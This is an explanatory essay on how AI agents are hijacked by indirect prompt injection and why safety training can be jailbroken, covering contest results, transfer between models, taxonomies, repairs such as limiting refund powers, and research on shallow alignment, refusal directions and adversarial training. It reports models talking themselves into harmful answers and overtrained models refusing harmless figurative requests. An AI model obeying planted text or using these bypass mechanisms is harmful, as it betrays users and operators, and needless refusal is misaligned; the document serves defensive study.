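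A public competition measured how much the choice of model affects the success of attempts to hijack AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, which the security company Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios, such as an assistant sorting through email. They controlled one piece of outside text and usually had to make the model take a specified harmful action without revealing it in the reply. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so most real attackers would probably do worse with a single message. The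 contest did not cover attacks that unfold over several turns.

The organisers in effect kept the applications the same and changed the model, and the attack success rate varied 17-fold. General ability doesn't explain the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on a graduate-level science test, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more, which suggests a good part of the fault lies in the models. Even so, contestants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and at least one on Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario.

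Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the replayed attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Twenty-one unrelated mistakes in the applications would not easily explain that. The models probably share a weakness in how they follow instructions, although every scenario was also designed to let a model read untrusted text and then act. Some of the overlap may come from the contestants, who could try on one model what had worked on another, and one person supplied all 63 attacks based on the template.

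The replay included Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. Attacks succeeded against it 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A provider can therefore reduce the weakness by changing the model, without help from application developers. But part of the gap arises because contestants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Tests of assistants that browse the web showed a similar pattern. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that when an injection hijacked GPT-5 on a task, other models were also hijacked on that task 82.5% of the time on average. For tasks on which DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model, was hijacked, the figure was 39.1%. Some of this difference arises because a more robust model fails on fewer tasks, so the same number of shared failures is a larger share of its total.

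Applications can also change the result without changing the model. *CounterSteer* (2026) replayed attacks from an earlier public challenge on models the attackers had not targeted. The test application's prompts contained two warnings against following instructions in outside text. With both warnings, 7.0% of the attacks succeeded. Removing both raised the rate to 25.4%, while keeping either one held it near 7.0%. The developer's warnings therefore prevented most of the successes, but only because training had taught the models to heed such warnings.

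In *CounterSteer*, at least 90% of the attacks that carried over to two unrelated models, gpt-oss and Qwen3-30B, used text that imitated the format of a conversation turn or a tool call. When these attacks worked, the model's written reasoning attributed the planted request to the user or the system. Attacks that disguised the text to get past detectors succeeded only about 0.4% of the time. So most injections fitted to one model fail on another, and those that still work tend to exploit the role confusion that Willison describes. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found that a stock injection succeeded against newer models between 0% and 3.6% of the time, but that a model trained to write injections could still succeed against frontier models it had not practised on.

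On this evidence, the tendency to obey a stranger's text is a weakness of the model, since it varies between models and persists when the same model is used in different applications. The theft of the address is a failure of the application, because the shop decided what the model would read and what it could do afterwards. A provider could fairly reply that the shop knew the model was fallible. That gives the shop a duty to limit the damage, but the model still made a mistake.

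### How the published classifications differ

Willison uses "jailbreaking" only for attacks on the safety filters built into models. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* follows this usage and describes prompt injection as an attack on how an application processes outside data. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) describes treating jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until an online discussion showed that the two terms referred to distinct problems.

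OWASP has gone less far in separating jailbreaking from prompt injection. In an early version of its list, the *LLM01* entry gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. The next edition's entry, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, called jailbreaking a form of prompt injection and said that people often use the two terms interchangeably. OWASP (2026) published its current edition in August. According to Respan, that edition still treats jailbreaking as a subset of direct injection in which the attacker aims to make the model violate its safety protocols.

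OWASP's definition of prompt injection doesn't cover every jailbreak. It defines prompt injection as input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. Someone who rents a model and writes both the system prompt and the request is the developer, and intends the result. If that person gets a recipe for poison gas, they have jailbroken the model without injecting anything. Willison's definitions classify this case correctly, but some messages fit both of his classes. A customer who asks a shop's AI assistant for the same recipe adds untrusted text to a trusted prompt and also attacks the model's safety training.

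*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks and harmful content separately. It places direct prompt injection under an objective called goal hijacking, and its definition includes getting past safety constraints, as OWASP's does. A separate list has 25 categories of harmful content. The customer's request for poison gas would be classified twice, by how the attack worked and by what it produced. This avoids choosing between the two descriptions but leaves open whether the shop or the provider should act.

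Chang and colleagues also compared their framework with MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and with AI 100-2, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They judged that ATLAS and OWASP's lists don't cover harmful content and that NIST's taxonomy partly covers it. NIST says that its terms and definitions aren't meant to be exhaustive. Cisco's comparison needs some caution because its researchers chose the seven categories, and only Cisco's framework gets full marks in all of them. The comparison also marks OWASP as not covering harmful content, although OWASP's entry on prompt injection includes jailbreaks that produce it. An appendix to the 2026 OWASP list maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, for organisations that use more than one.

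OWASP now bases its ranking partly on incident records, and the results depend heavily on how reviewers categorize them. Its reviewers collected 7,714 incidents and found enough detail to classify 6,639. The final ranking gave these records a quarter of the weight and a vote by practitioners three quarters. Prompt injection came first, but on incidents alone it would have fallen out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried. Categorization could lower it too. When an attacker plants an instruction that makes a model misuse an overly powerful tool, as in the Cline case, a reviewer could reasonably file the incident under excessive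 agency, which rose from sixth place to third.

### Who can repair each failure

The provider has to fix the shop's gas problem. Although OWASP classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, it advises in its 2025 entry that developers can reduce prompt injection through system prompts and input handling, but that preventing jailbreaks requires updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms.

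The shop can fix most of the other failures itself, without a better model. It can calculate discounts in code, keep passwords out of the system prompt, check database queries before running them, and give the lookup tool an account that can read orders but not alter them. It would still need these safeguards if the model improved.

Fixing indirect prompt injection takes work from both the provider and the shop that uses the model. The provider can train the model to rank its sources more reliably. A shop that runs an open-weight model can also modify the model directly. *CounterSteer* describes a defence that adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs. The defended version of Qwen still answered in every test episode and took no false actions when there was no injection. A shop that rents a closed model has to build its defences into the software around it. HackerDNA reports that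 OWASP concedes in its guidance that there is no reliable way to prevent prompt injection. HackerDNA also warns that an attacker may manipulate a second model set to guard the first.

The alternative is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. One of Willison's early recommendations was to "limit the blast radius", and the 2026 OWASP list cites his "lethal trifecta" as a check to make before launch. An assistant is especially vulnerable if it can read private data, take in untrusted content and send information outside. The shop's assistant does all three if it looks up orders, reads reviews and can send messages. Taking away order lookups would make it nearly useless, but the shop could stop it from reading reviews during conversations that involve a customer's account, or restrict messages to the customer's own address. HackerDNA says that removing any one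 of the three closes the high-impact route. That is true of data theft, but a planted review could still trigger an improper refund without the assistant sending anything outside.

For such harmful actions, Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that keep untrusted text from controlling what the system does. For example, the shop's software could choose the tools for each question before the model sees any reviews. A question about a noisy kettle would need only the reviews, so a planted instruction might distort the answer but couldn't add a refund. The assistant would be less flexible, because it could no longer decide to take a further step based on what it read. Where that is too restrictive, the software can instead check each action before carrying it out, comparing a requested refund with the customer's order and holding large refunds for an employee to review.

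Suppose 1,000 planted reviews each try to trigger one refund. At the contest's lowest success rate, 0.5%, about five would succeed, and at its highest, 8.5%, about 85. The shop's code pays no more than £50 per refund without an employee's approval, so the loss would be at most about £250 with the most robust model and £4,250 with the least. Without the limit, a single success could cost as much as the shop's most expensive order. The limit doesn't change how often the model obeys a planted instruction. If the bank's help desk runs the same model and reads outside documents, it faces the same attacks, and its losses depend on what its own code allows.

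## Why safety training can be bypassed

Pretraining leaves knowledge of poisonous gases in a model's weights, and safety training only makes the model less likely to write it out. In 2023 and 2024, researchers proposed four explanations for why certain inputs can undo this effect. The first is that there are conflicts and gaps in what developers train models to do. The second is that most of the training seems to act on the first few words of an answer, and the third is that refusals depend on a narrow internal signal. The fourth is a theorem about what prompts can do to a model that still has some tendency to misbehave. Each explanation favours a different repair.

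### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use. But a user can make a dangerous request and add a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the answer that is hard to follow while refusing. Some of the model's training then favours following the instruction and some favours refusing, and the model may answer the dangerous request. Wei and colleagues call this failure "competing objectives".

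"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls a second failure mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may learn to read an obscure encoding without ever being trained to refuse a harmful request written in it. The model can then understand and answer such a request, but its training to refuse doesn't carry over.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, the current OpenAI and Anthropic models in spring 2023. When they made 32 requests from the companies' own tests without any attack, GPT-4 gave a forbidden answer to one and Claude to none. The strongest attack on GPT-4, which combined several techniques, succeeded on 94% of the requests, and the strongest on Claude succeeded on 84%. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. On another 317 requests, they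 used only the three best attacks, and at least one worked 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. These models are more than three years old, so the rates are of historical interest only.

The control experiments give more direct evidence of the cause. Two attacks gave GPT-4 instructions about how to begin or word its answer, and they succeeded on 22% and 25% of the 32 requests. When the researchers rewrote the instructions so that they no longer interfered with a refusal, the rates dropped to 6% and zero. To test mismatched generalisation, the researchers encoded the requests, and the more capable model was more vulnerable. GPT-4 complied with 34%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mainly because it couldn't read them, and 91% of its responses were too confused to classify.

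Wei and colleagues concluded that building larger models would solve neither problem. A larger model can read more kinds of input, and safety training has to cover all of them. The conflict between objectives comes from the training itself. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, it penalised changes that took the model too far from its pretrained version, including changes that made it safer. Training against known attacks was not enough either. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but other attacks still worked.

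The evidence is indirect because Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the weights or training data of any of the three models. Their strongest attacks also exploited both failures at once, so the headline success rates don't isolate the contribution of each. It may also be possible to assign almost any successful jailbreak to one category or the other after the fact. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood, though *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reported new support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine several techniques.

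### The first few words of an answer

Safety training can get most of its visible effect by changing only the first few tokens of a model's answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shortcut shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. On one set of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version of the model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. When the researchers made its answers start with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, because pretraining had already taught the model how a refusal continues.

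To find out whether real training takes this shortcut, they compared the safety-trained and pretrained versions on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. At position k in the answer, both versions received the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. The researchers then measured how far the two predictions of the next token diverged:

divergence at k = sum over all tokens v of P_trained(v) × log [P_trained(v) / P_pretrained(v)]

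The divergence is zero when the two versions make identical predictions. If only two tokens were possible, and one version gave them probabilities of 90% and 10% while the other gave 10% and 90%, the divergence would be about 1.76. For both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the model with safety training continued it much as the model without it would.

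Suppose safety training cuts the probability that a model starts to comply with a harmful request from 50% to 0.1%, but once it starts, it still gives a harmful answer 80% of the time. The total probability of a harmful answer is then 0.08%, which looks safe in testing. But if an attacker can cause the model to start complying in some other way, the probability rises to 80%. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

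They then trained the model further on 256 harmful requests, with example answers that start harmfully and turn into refusals. The effect on three kinds of attack was as follows.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
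| Unusual settings for picking tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little of its usefulness. Its win rate against an older model in a standard comparison fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Attacks that supply the opening of the model's answer nearly stopped working, as the account predicts. But the attack that uses optimised text still succeeded half as often as before, which suggests that it doesn't depend on shallow training alone, or that the new training was still not deep enough.

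Qi and colleagues attribute the shortcut to gaps in the training data. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a page of harmful instructions and then refuse to continue. In the later stages, the model is trained on its own answers, which nearly always open with a refusal, so it rarely produces a harmful continuation that could be penalised.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical reason. Training changes the weights most where the model's predictions are most wrong. After a few words of refusal, the pretrained model already predicts the rest quite well, so there is little left to correct. If it gives each later token in the training example a probability above 1 − ε, then the gradient of its prediction (how strongly that prediction responds to a small change in the weights) is smaller than

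C × √(2ε)

where C is a fixed limit on how strongly the model's raw scores respond to such changes. With ε = 0.02, the gradient is less than a fifth of C. Real text is less predictable than the theorem requires, however. Lyu and colleagues consider probabilities of around 0.5 already high for open-ended language, and with ε = 0.5 the formula gives C itself, which rules out nothing. Their measurements on two Llama models do show predictions becoming much more confident after the first few tokens, so the theorem probably describes a real tendency in exaggerated form. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a different explanation for the same pattern, namely that the training signal weakens at later tokens because each depends on a longer stretch of preceding text.

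Newer work has qualified the claim. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage placed well inside a refusal could turn the rest of the answer harmful, even after many tokens of safe text. A longer refusal doesn't prevent this, so they argue that training should teach a model to abandon a harmful passage wherever it occurs, rather than aim for depth. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart from the model's internal activity as the answer gets longer. Even deep into an answer, the model therefore has the information it needs to stop, but ordinary training doesn't teach it to use that information to do so.

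Other training methods affect more of the answer than the ones Qi and colleagues examined. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages and measures how strongly it suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. The measure is the log of the token's probability before training minus the log of its probability afterwards. At tokens 20 to 100, the average across the models tested was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the baseline method. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 8,000 times less likely with staged training and 27 times less likely with the baseline. Even the baseline had some effect well beyond the opening of the answer.

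### A direction for refusal

A language model encodes a prompt as long lists of numbers, called representations. A list of 4,000 numbers can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions, and a direction is one way of moving through that space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found a single direction that they could remove from the representations to largely stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the same direction made the model refuse harmless ones.

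This intervention requires access to the weights, so nobody can do it through a chat window. The result still helps explain jailbreaks, because an input may weaken the same signal. *HARC* (2026) compares how three attacks affect two internal signals, one that tracks whether a request is harmful and one that tracks refusal. A role-play attack suppressed the refusal signal while the model was processing the prompt, but left the harmfulness signal intact. An attack that disguises the request as a programming task suppressed both. A third attack, in which another model rewrites the request, suppressed the harmfulness signal even though the refusal signal was active.

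These results differ from the single-direction account. In a review of the research, *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Zhao and others showing that the harmfulness and refusal signals affect behaviour separately, so a model can encode a request as harmful and still comply. *HARC* proposes training that ties the two signals together so that an attack can't easily suppress only one.

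Refusal also seems to have more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used a different method to search Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They found cone-shaped regions of the space in which every direction controls refusal. Some of these directions worked independently, so removing one did not change the effect of another.

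*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) partly reconciles the two pictures. Joad and colleagues looked at eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests too vague to answer and of things the model can't do, in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each kind had its own direction. The typical cosine similarity between these directions in Gemma 2 was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Yet strengthening nearly any of the eleven made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, until they refused almost everything. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether it cited the law or asked for clarification.

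Removing directions gave less uniform results. Removing only the direction for general safety refusals undid just 12.5%, 14.1% and 1.8% of the three models' refusals in a mixed test set. Removing a direction calculated from all eleven kinds of refusal together undid 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. Within each model, the kinds of refusal evidently share a common core, with more specialised parts around it. The finding of Arditi and colleagues is therefore approximately right. A single well-chosen direction can still switch off most refusals, but it combines several mechanisms. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion weights or more, where the parts might be more independent.

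### A theorem about prompts

None of the accounts so far rules out a perfect repair. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that, under certain assumptions, there isn't one. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The weight α is the share of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1, for very bad, and +1, for very good. The theorem then needs three things to be true:

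- α is greater than zero, however small.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. In text written by the bad part, their predictions of the next sentence diverge by more than some fixed amount β on average, no matter how much text has gone before.
- The bad part stays bad. Its average score is at or below some negative number γ after every possible prompt.

If so, then for any small number ε there is a prompt after which the average score of the whole model is below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most

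(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

The proof works like the reasoning of someone who has an anonymous letter and two suspects. At first one suspect may seem very unlikely, but each sentence in that person's style shifts the odds. A model mixed from two parts behaves as if it made the same calculation about the text in front of it:

odds of the bad part after the prompt = [α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)]

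Each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies the odds of the bad part over the good one by about e to the power β. If α is one in a million and β is 2, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 7.4. Seven sentences then make the two parts roughly equally likely, and nine make the bad part about 66 times as likely as the good one. If better safety training cut α to one in a billion, an attacker would need only three or four more sentences. If the developer also generated 1,000 answers each time and kept the best-behaved one, the attacker would need another three or four.

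The theorem's argument works only if harmful text makes further harmful text more likely, which its second and third conditions guarantee. If a model wrote a harmful sentence at random one time in a thousand, whatever came before, no prompt could raise that probability. People often leave this requirement out and summarise the theorem as saying that some prompt can elicit any behaviour that has a probability above zero. As explained earlier, standard models give every possible answer such a probability, so on this reading every model would be open to every jailbreak.

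Real models have some of this tendency, as the results of Qi and colleagues show. It is hard to test whether they meet the conditions exactly, because nobody can extract the two parts from a trained model. As a stand-in for the bad part, Wolf and colleagues used a version of Llama 2 13B that they had trained to behave badly. From the original chat model's responses, they estimated that a prompt of about three sentences would make it behave badly too, and it did at about that length. But they had deliberately made the stand-in different from the original, so the result is weak evidence that the original contains such a distinct part. They tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are more like personality traits than giving instructions for a weapon is. The theorem also scores only the next sentence, whereas a useful answer to a dangerous request may run to pages.

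The third condition, that the bad part never recovers, is probably the weakest, because Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to recover. Such training might leave a much smaller part that never recovers, in which case the theorem would still apply with a longer prompt. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that a provider's cap on prompt length might in principle act as a guardrail. The theorem also doesn't cover external classifiers. It is therefore a good reason to doubt that making bad behaviour rarer will make it impossible to elicit, but it doesn't prove that a short jailbreak exists for every request to every current model.

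The estimated β of the pretrained Llama model was only a fifth of that of the safety-trained one. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and therefore easier to elicit with the right prompt. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses similar language but is about the best result any training method can reach from a given pretrained model and a given way of scoring answers.

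### Where the accounts agree and compete

All four accounts describe safety training as changing the model's tendencies but not its underlying abilities. The signals in *HARC* look like internal counterparts of the two failures that Wei and colleagues described from the model's behavior. In the role-play attack, the model still encodes the request as harmful but the refusal signal is weak, as expected if another objective had outweighed safety. In the programming attack, the harmfulness signal is weak, as expected if safety training had never covered requests in that form. The match is imperfect, because the third attack suppresses recognition of harm but leaves the refusal signal active, which fits neither failure.

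Shallow alignment and the theorem both depend on a model's tendency to continue in the manner of the text it already has. The passages that Lyu and colleagues inserted late show the same tendency in the middle of an answer. Competing objectives partly explain why a compliant opening is so effective, since pretraining strongly favours consistent text over an abrupt reversal.

These accounts imply different fixes. If mismatched generalisation is the main cause, developers should add more languages, formats and disguises to the safety data. That would do little about competing objectives, which Wei and colleagues suggested addressing by building human values into pretraining. If shallowness is the main cause, training on examples of recovery should help against many attacks, and it did, though unevenly. The research on directions suggests strengthening the internal signals and making them harder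 to separate. On Wolf and colleagues' account, all of these measures would only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs.

No experiment has yet shown which of these explanations is correct, and each may be correct for different attacks. Nearly all of the measurements of model internals come from open-weight models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Training models to reason about safety rules

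Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering, which could make their refusals harder to bypass. A model that works out what a disguised request is asking for can compare it with a rule, even if that kind of disguise was absent from its training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes the standard method of training models to do this, called deliberative alignment. A capable model receives a request together with the relevant safety rules, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. Developers remove the rules from the text, discard the examples that a scoring model rates poorly, and train another model on the rest, so that it has to recall the rules from memory. A second round of training rewards that model for safe answers.

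*ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B on safety reasoning it had generated itself cut its average failure rate on safety tests from 19.57% to 4.50%, while its performance on mathematics and science problems stayed about the same or improved. Training a model to reason about safety can also change its behavior further into the response than Qi and colleagues found. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies their token-by-token measurement to a model trained this way and finds that it diverges strongly from the original model throughout the reasoning and answer on harmful requests, but only slightly on ordinary ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first writes an assessment of the conversation and then commits to a decision. Most of the divergence occurs in the assessment and around the decision, and it fades afterwards. The effect of the training is still concentrated in one place, but an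 attacker can no longer defeat it just by changing the first words of the reply.

Pathmanathan and Huang found that some of a model's old behaviour survives safety training. They trained six smaller "student" models on reasoning from seven more capable ones. The students learned to write safety reasoning but sometimes still gave harmful answers, and when they did, their internal activity was closer to that of the original model before this training. For many of the requests on which a student failed, it gave a safe answer in more than half of eight tries. Choosing the answer whose internal activity least resembled the original model's lowered the attack success rate by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the test. It also reduced the students' performance by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge, more than the "minimal loss" the researchers claim.

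A more basic objection is that the reasoning may have little effect on whether the model refuses. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open-weight reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b, on 2,500 harmful and at least 2,885 harmless requests. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, using only the model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. Given one request that the model would refuse and one that it would answer, the classifier rated the first as more likely to be refused 84% to 95% of the time. The token itself was almost useless for the prediction, so the information was in the internal activity.

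Ri and colleagues then cut the reasoning off at various points and had the model finish its answer eight times from each. Where q is the share of the eight answers that were refusals, they averaged the quantity

4 × q × (1 − q)

which is 1 if refusals and compliant answers are evenly split and 0 if all eight agree. After only the first fifth of the reasoning, it was already below 0.2 for every model. A value of 0.19 corresponds to a 95% to 5% split. Text that seemed to weigh the arguments for and against complying usually came when the outcome was already settled. Switching the reasoning on changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of requests, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless ones. Three of the four became more compliant across the board, and gpt-oss-20b refused more across the board.

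Ri and colleagues point out that an early decision can still be a good one, since many requests are easy to classify. Their results are also consistent with the improvements from safety-reasoning training, which may work by improving the model's first reaction, with the reasoning adding less than it appears to. But across several published methods they examined, as harmful answers fell, models also refused more harmless requests and showed weaker signs of real deliberation.

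Reasoning can even work against safety. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that began answering harmful requests after further training on harmless reasoning problems. In their written reasoning, the models identified a request as harmful and then produced an excuse for answering it, without an attacker supplying one.

### Training against attacks

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that defeat the current model, train it to refuse them, and repeat. The model usually learns to resist the attacks it was trained on but remains open to others, as Claude v1.3 did in 2023. *CHASE* (2026) tries to avoid this by using a second model as the attacker. Without ready-made templates, the attacker learns by trial and error which ways of rewriting a request get past the model being trained. The model trained against this attacker also became more resistant to other kinds of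 attack.

Lyu and colleagues apply the same principle within the model's answer. Their method inserts harmful passages at random points in refusals, selects the one most likely to draw the model away from refusing, and trains the model to resume its refusal from there. This training made the model more robust to that attack and worked reasonably well against several ordinary jailbreaks. They describe the method as a first attempt. Neither experiment tests Wolf and colleagues' prediction that a determined attacker would succeed with a longer prompt.

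In *CHASE*, the attacker learned to hide harmful requests in stories, games and figures of speech, and the defender came to treat these forms as warning signs in themselves. As a result, it refused more than 70% of harmless prompts that used figurative language, asked about the private lives of fictional characters or described something safe as part of a game. It did better on harmless factual questions, answering more than 60%. Joad and colleagues' finding that different kinds of refusal share a core suggests that such side effects are common partly because strengthening refusal in one area tends to strengthen it in others. For the online shop, a model trained in this way might be less likely to explain how to make a poisonous gas, but also less likely to help a customer who uses a violent figure of speech to ask for a quiet kettle.

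## What it means for a jailbreak to transfer, and how often it happens

Every leading provider trains its models in broadly the same way, so any of their models could have the weaknesses described above. That doesn't mean one jailbreak will work on all of them. Someone who reports that a jailbreak "works on every model" may mean any of three things:

- The same text works on several models.
- The same technique works on several models, once the attacker has adapted the text to each.
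- Every model falls to some attack, which may be a different attack each time.

Strictly speaking, a jailbreak transfers only if the identical text works on more than one model. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, say that a jailbreak made for one model transfers to another if it gets a harmful response from both. Attackers value such a text because they can develop it on an open-weight model, where no provider is watching, and send it to a closed model just once. If they need to adapt the text, they may fail many times on the closed model first, and the provider may notice.

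A jailbreak's reported success rate on a model can depend heavily on whether the attack was adapted to that model. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that puts an invented conversation before a harmful request and revises the conversation based on the target's responses. When the program could adapt its conversations to gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger open-weight model, it got nearly complete harmful answers to 90% of 50 requests. Conversations developed on three other open-weight models and replayed unchanged on gpt-oss-120b succeeded only 2%, 6% and 24% of the time.

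Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure that covers the ground between one text for all models and a separate text for each. If k is the smallest number of different inputs that together break a chosen share of M models, their measure is

systemic adversarial robustness = k / M

If the aim is to break all of ten models, the measure is 0.1 when one text breaks them all and 1 when each model needs its own text. It is also defined as 1 when no set of inputs can break enough of the models, so a score of 1 can mean either that the models are very safe or that they are weak in different ways. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran a small experiment with 20 programs that recognise handwritten digits, training all of them on the labels of a single teacher model. It then took fewer different attacks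 to break most of the programs, although attacks on each program alone succeeded about as often as before. Success rates for individual models therefore can't show how much weakness the models share.

### Comparing transfer with a base rate

A model may answer some harmful requests without any attack, and those answers shouldn't count as transfer. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an image optimised on a small open-weight model to make models comply with harmful requests. The attack success rate on GPT-5 was 24% without any attack and 26% with the image, so the 26% alone would overstate transfer. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 30% without the image and 20% with it, so if the image had any effect, it seems to have made harmful answers less likely.

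An attack also needs comparing with other attacks on the same target. Suppose models A and B each fail on 10% of a large set of attacks. If their failures are independent, both fail on

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

or 1% of the attacks. But if 60% of the attacks that beat A also beat B, both fail on

0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06

or 6%. The 60% looks high only because B usually fails 10% of the time. If B failed on 60% of all attacks, the same 60% would be no evidence of a link between the models.

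Even a sixfold excess doesn't prove that the two models share a particular flaw. The same excess could arise if 500 of 600 attacks never worked on either model, and each of the other 100 had a 60% chance of beating A and an independent 60% chance of beating B. On average, 60 attacks would beat A, 60 would beat B and 36 would beat both, which again gives failure rates of 10%, 10% and 6%. The excess would exist only because some attacks are stronger than others, or because some requests are easier to get answered.

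In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, on which the models had appeared to make the same mistakes far more often than independent models would. Once the baseline, meaning the overlap expected from independent models, allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess disappeared, and some of the correlations became slightly negative. But they had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own mistakes. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, any question that all of them got wrong counted as hard, and the models looked independent. Adding other companies' models showed that some of these questions were hard mainly for OpenAI's. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of shared failure, so a claim of excess shared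 failure means little without its baseline.

Jailbreak defences raise the same difficulty. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares the requests on which different safeguards fail, using a correlation that is 0 for unrelated failures and 1 for identical ones. For models A and B above, it would be

(0.06 − 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.56

The experiment gave no sign that any pair of safeguards shared weaknesses beyond the fact that some requests were easier to get answered. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.65 for 15 pairs of safeguards, but it was 0.62 even between two independent runs of the same attack with no safeguard.

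### A second provider as a backup

Suppose the online shop runs its assistant on model A and keeps model B, from another provider, in reserve. This should protect it well against outages, since the two companies' servers will usually fail at different times. It protects less well against jailbreaks, because the same attack can work on both models. Suppose each model fails on 10% of attacks, so 100 of the 1,000 in circulation beat A. If the models' failures were independent, only 10 of those 100 would still work after a switch to B, but if 60% carry over, 60 would. Switching also doesn't help against an attacker who starts afresh, because B fails on as many attacks overall as A.

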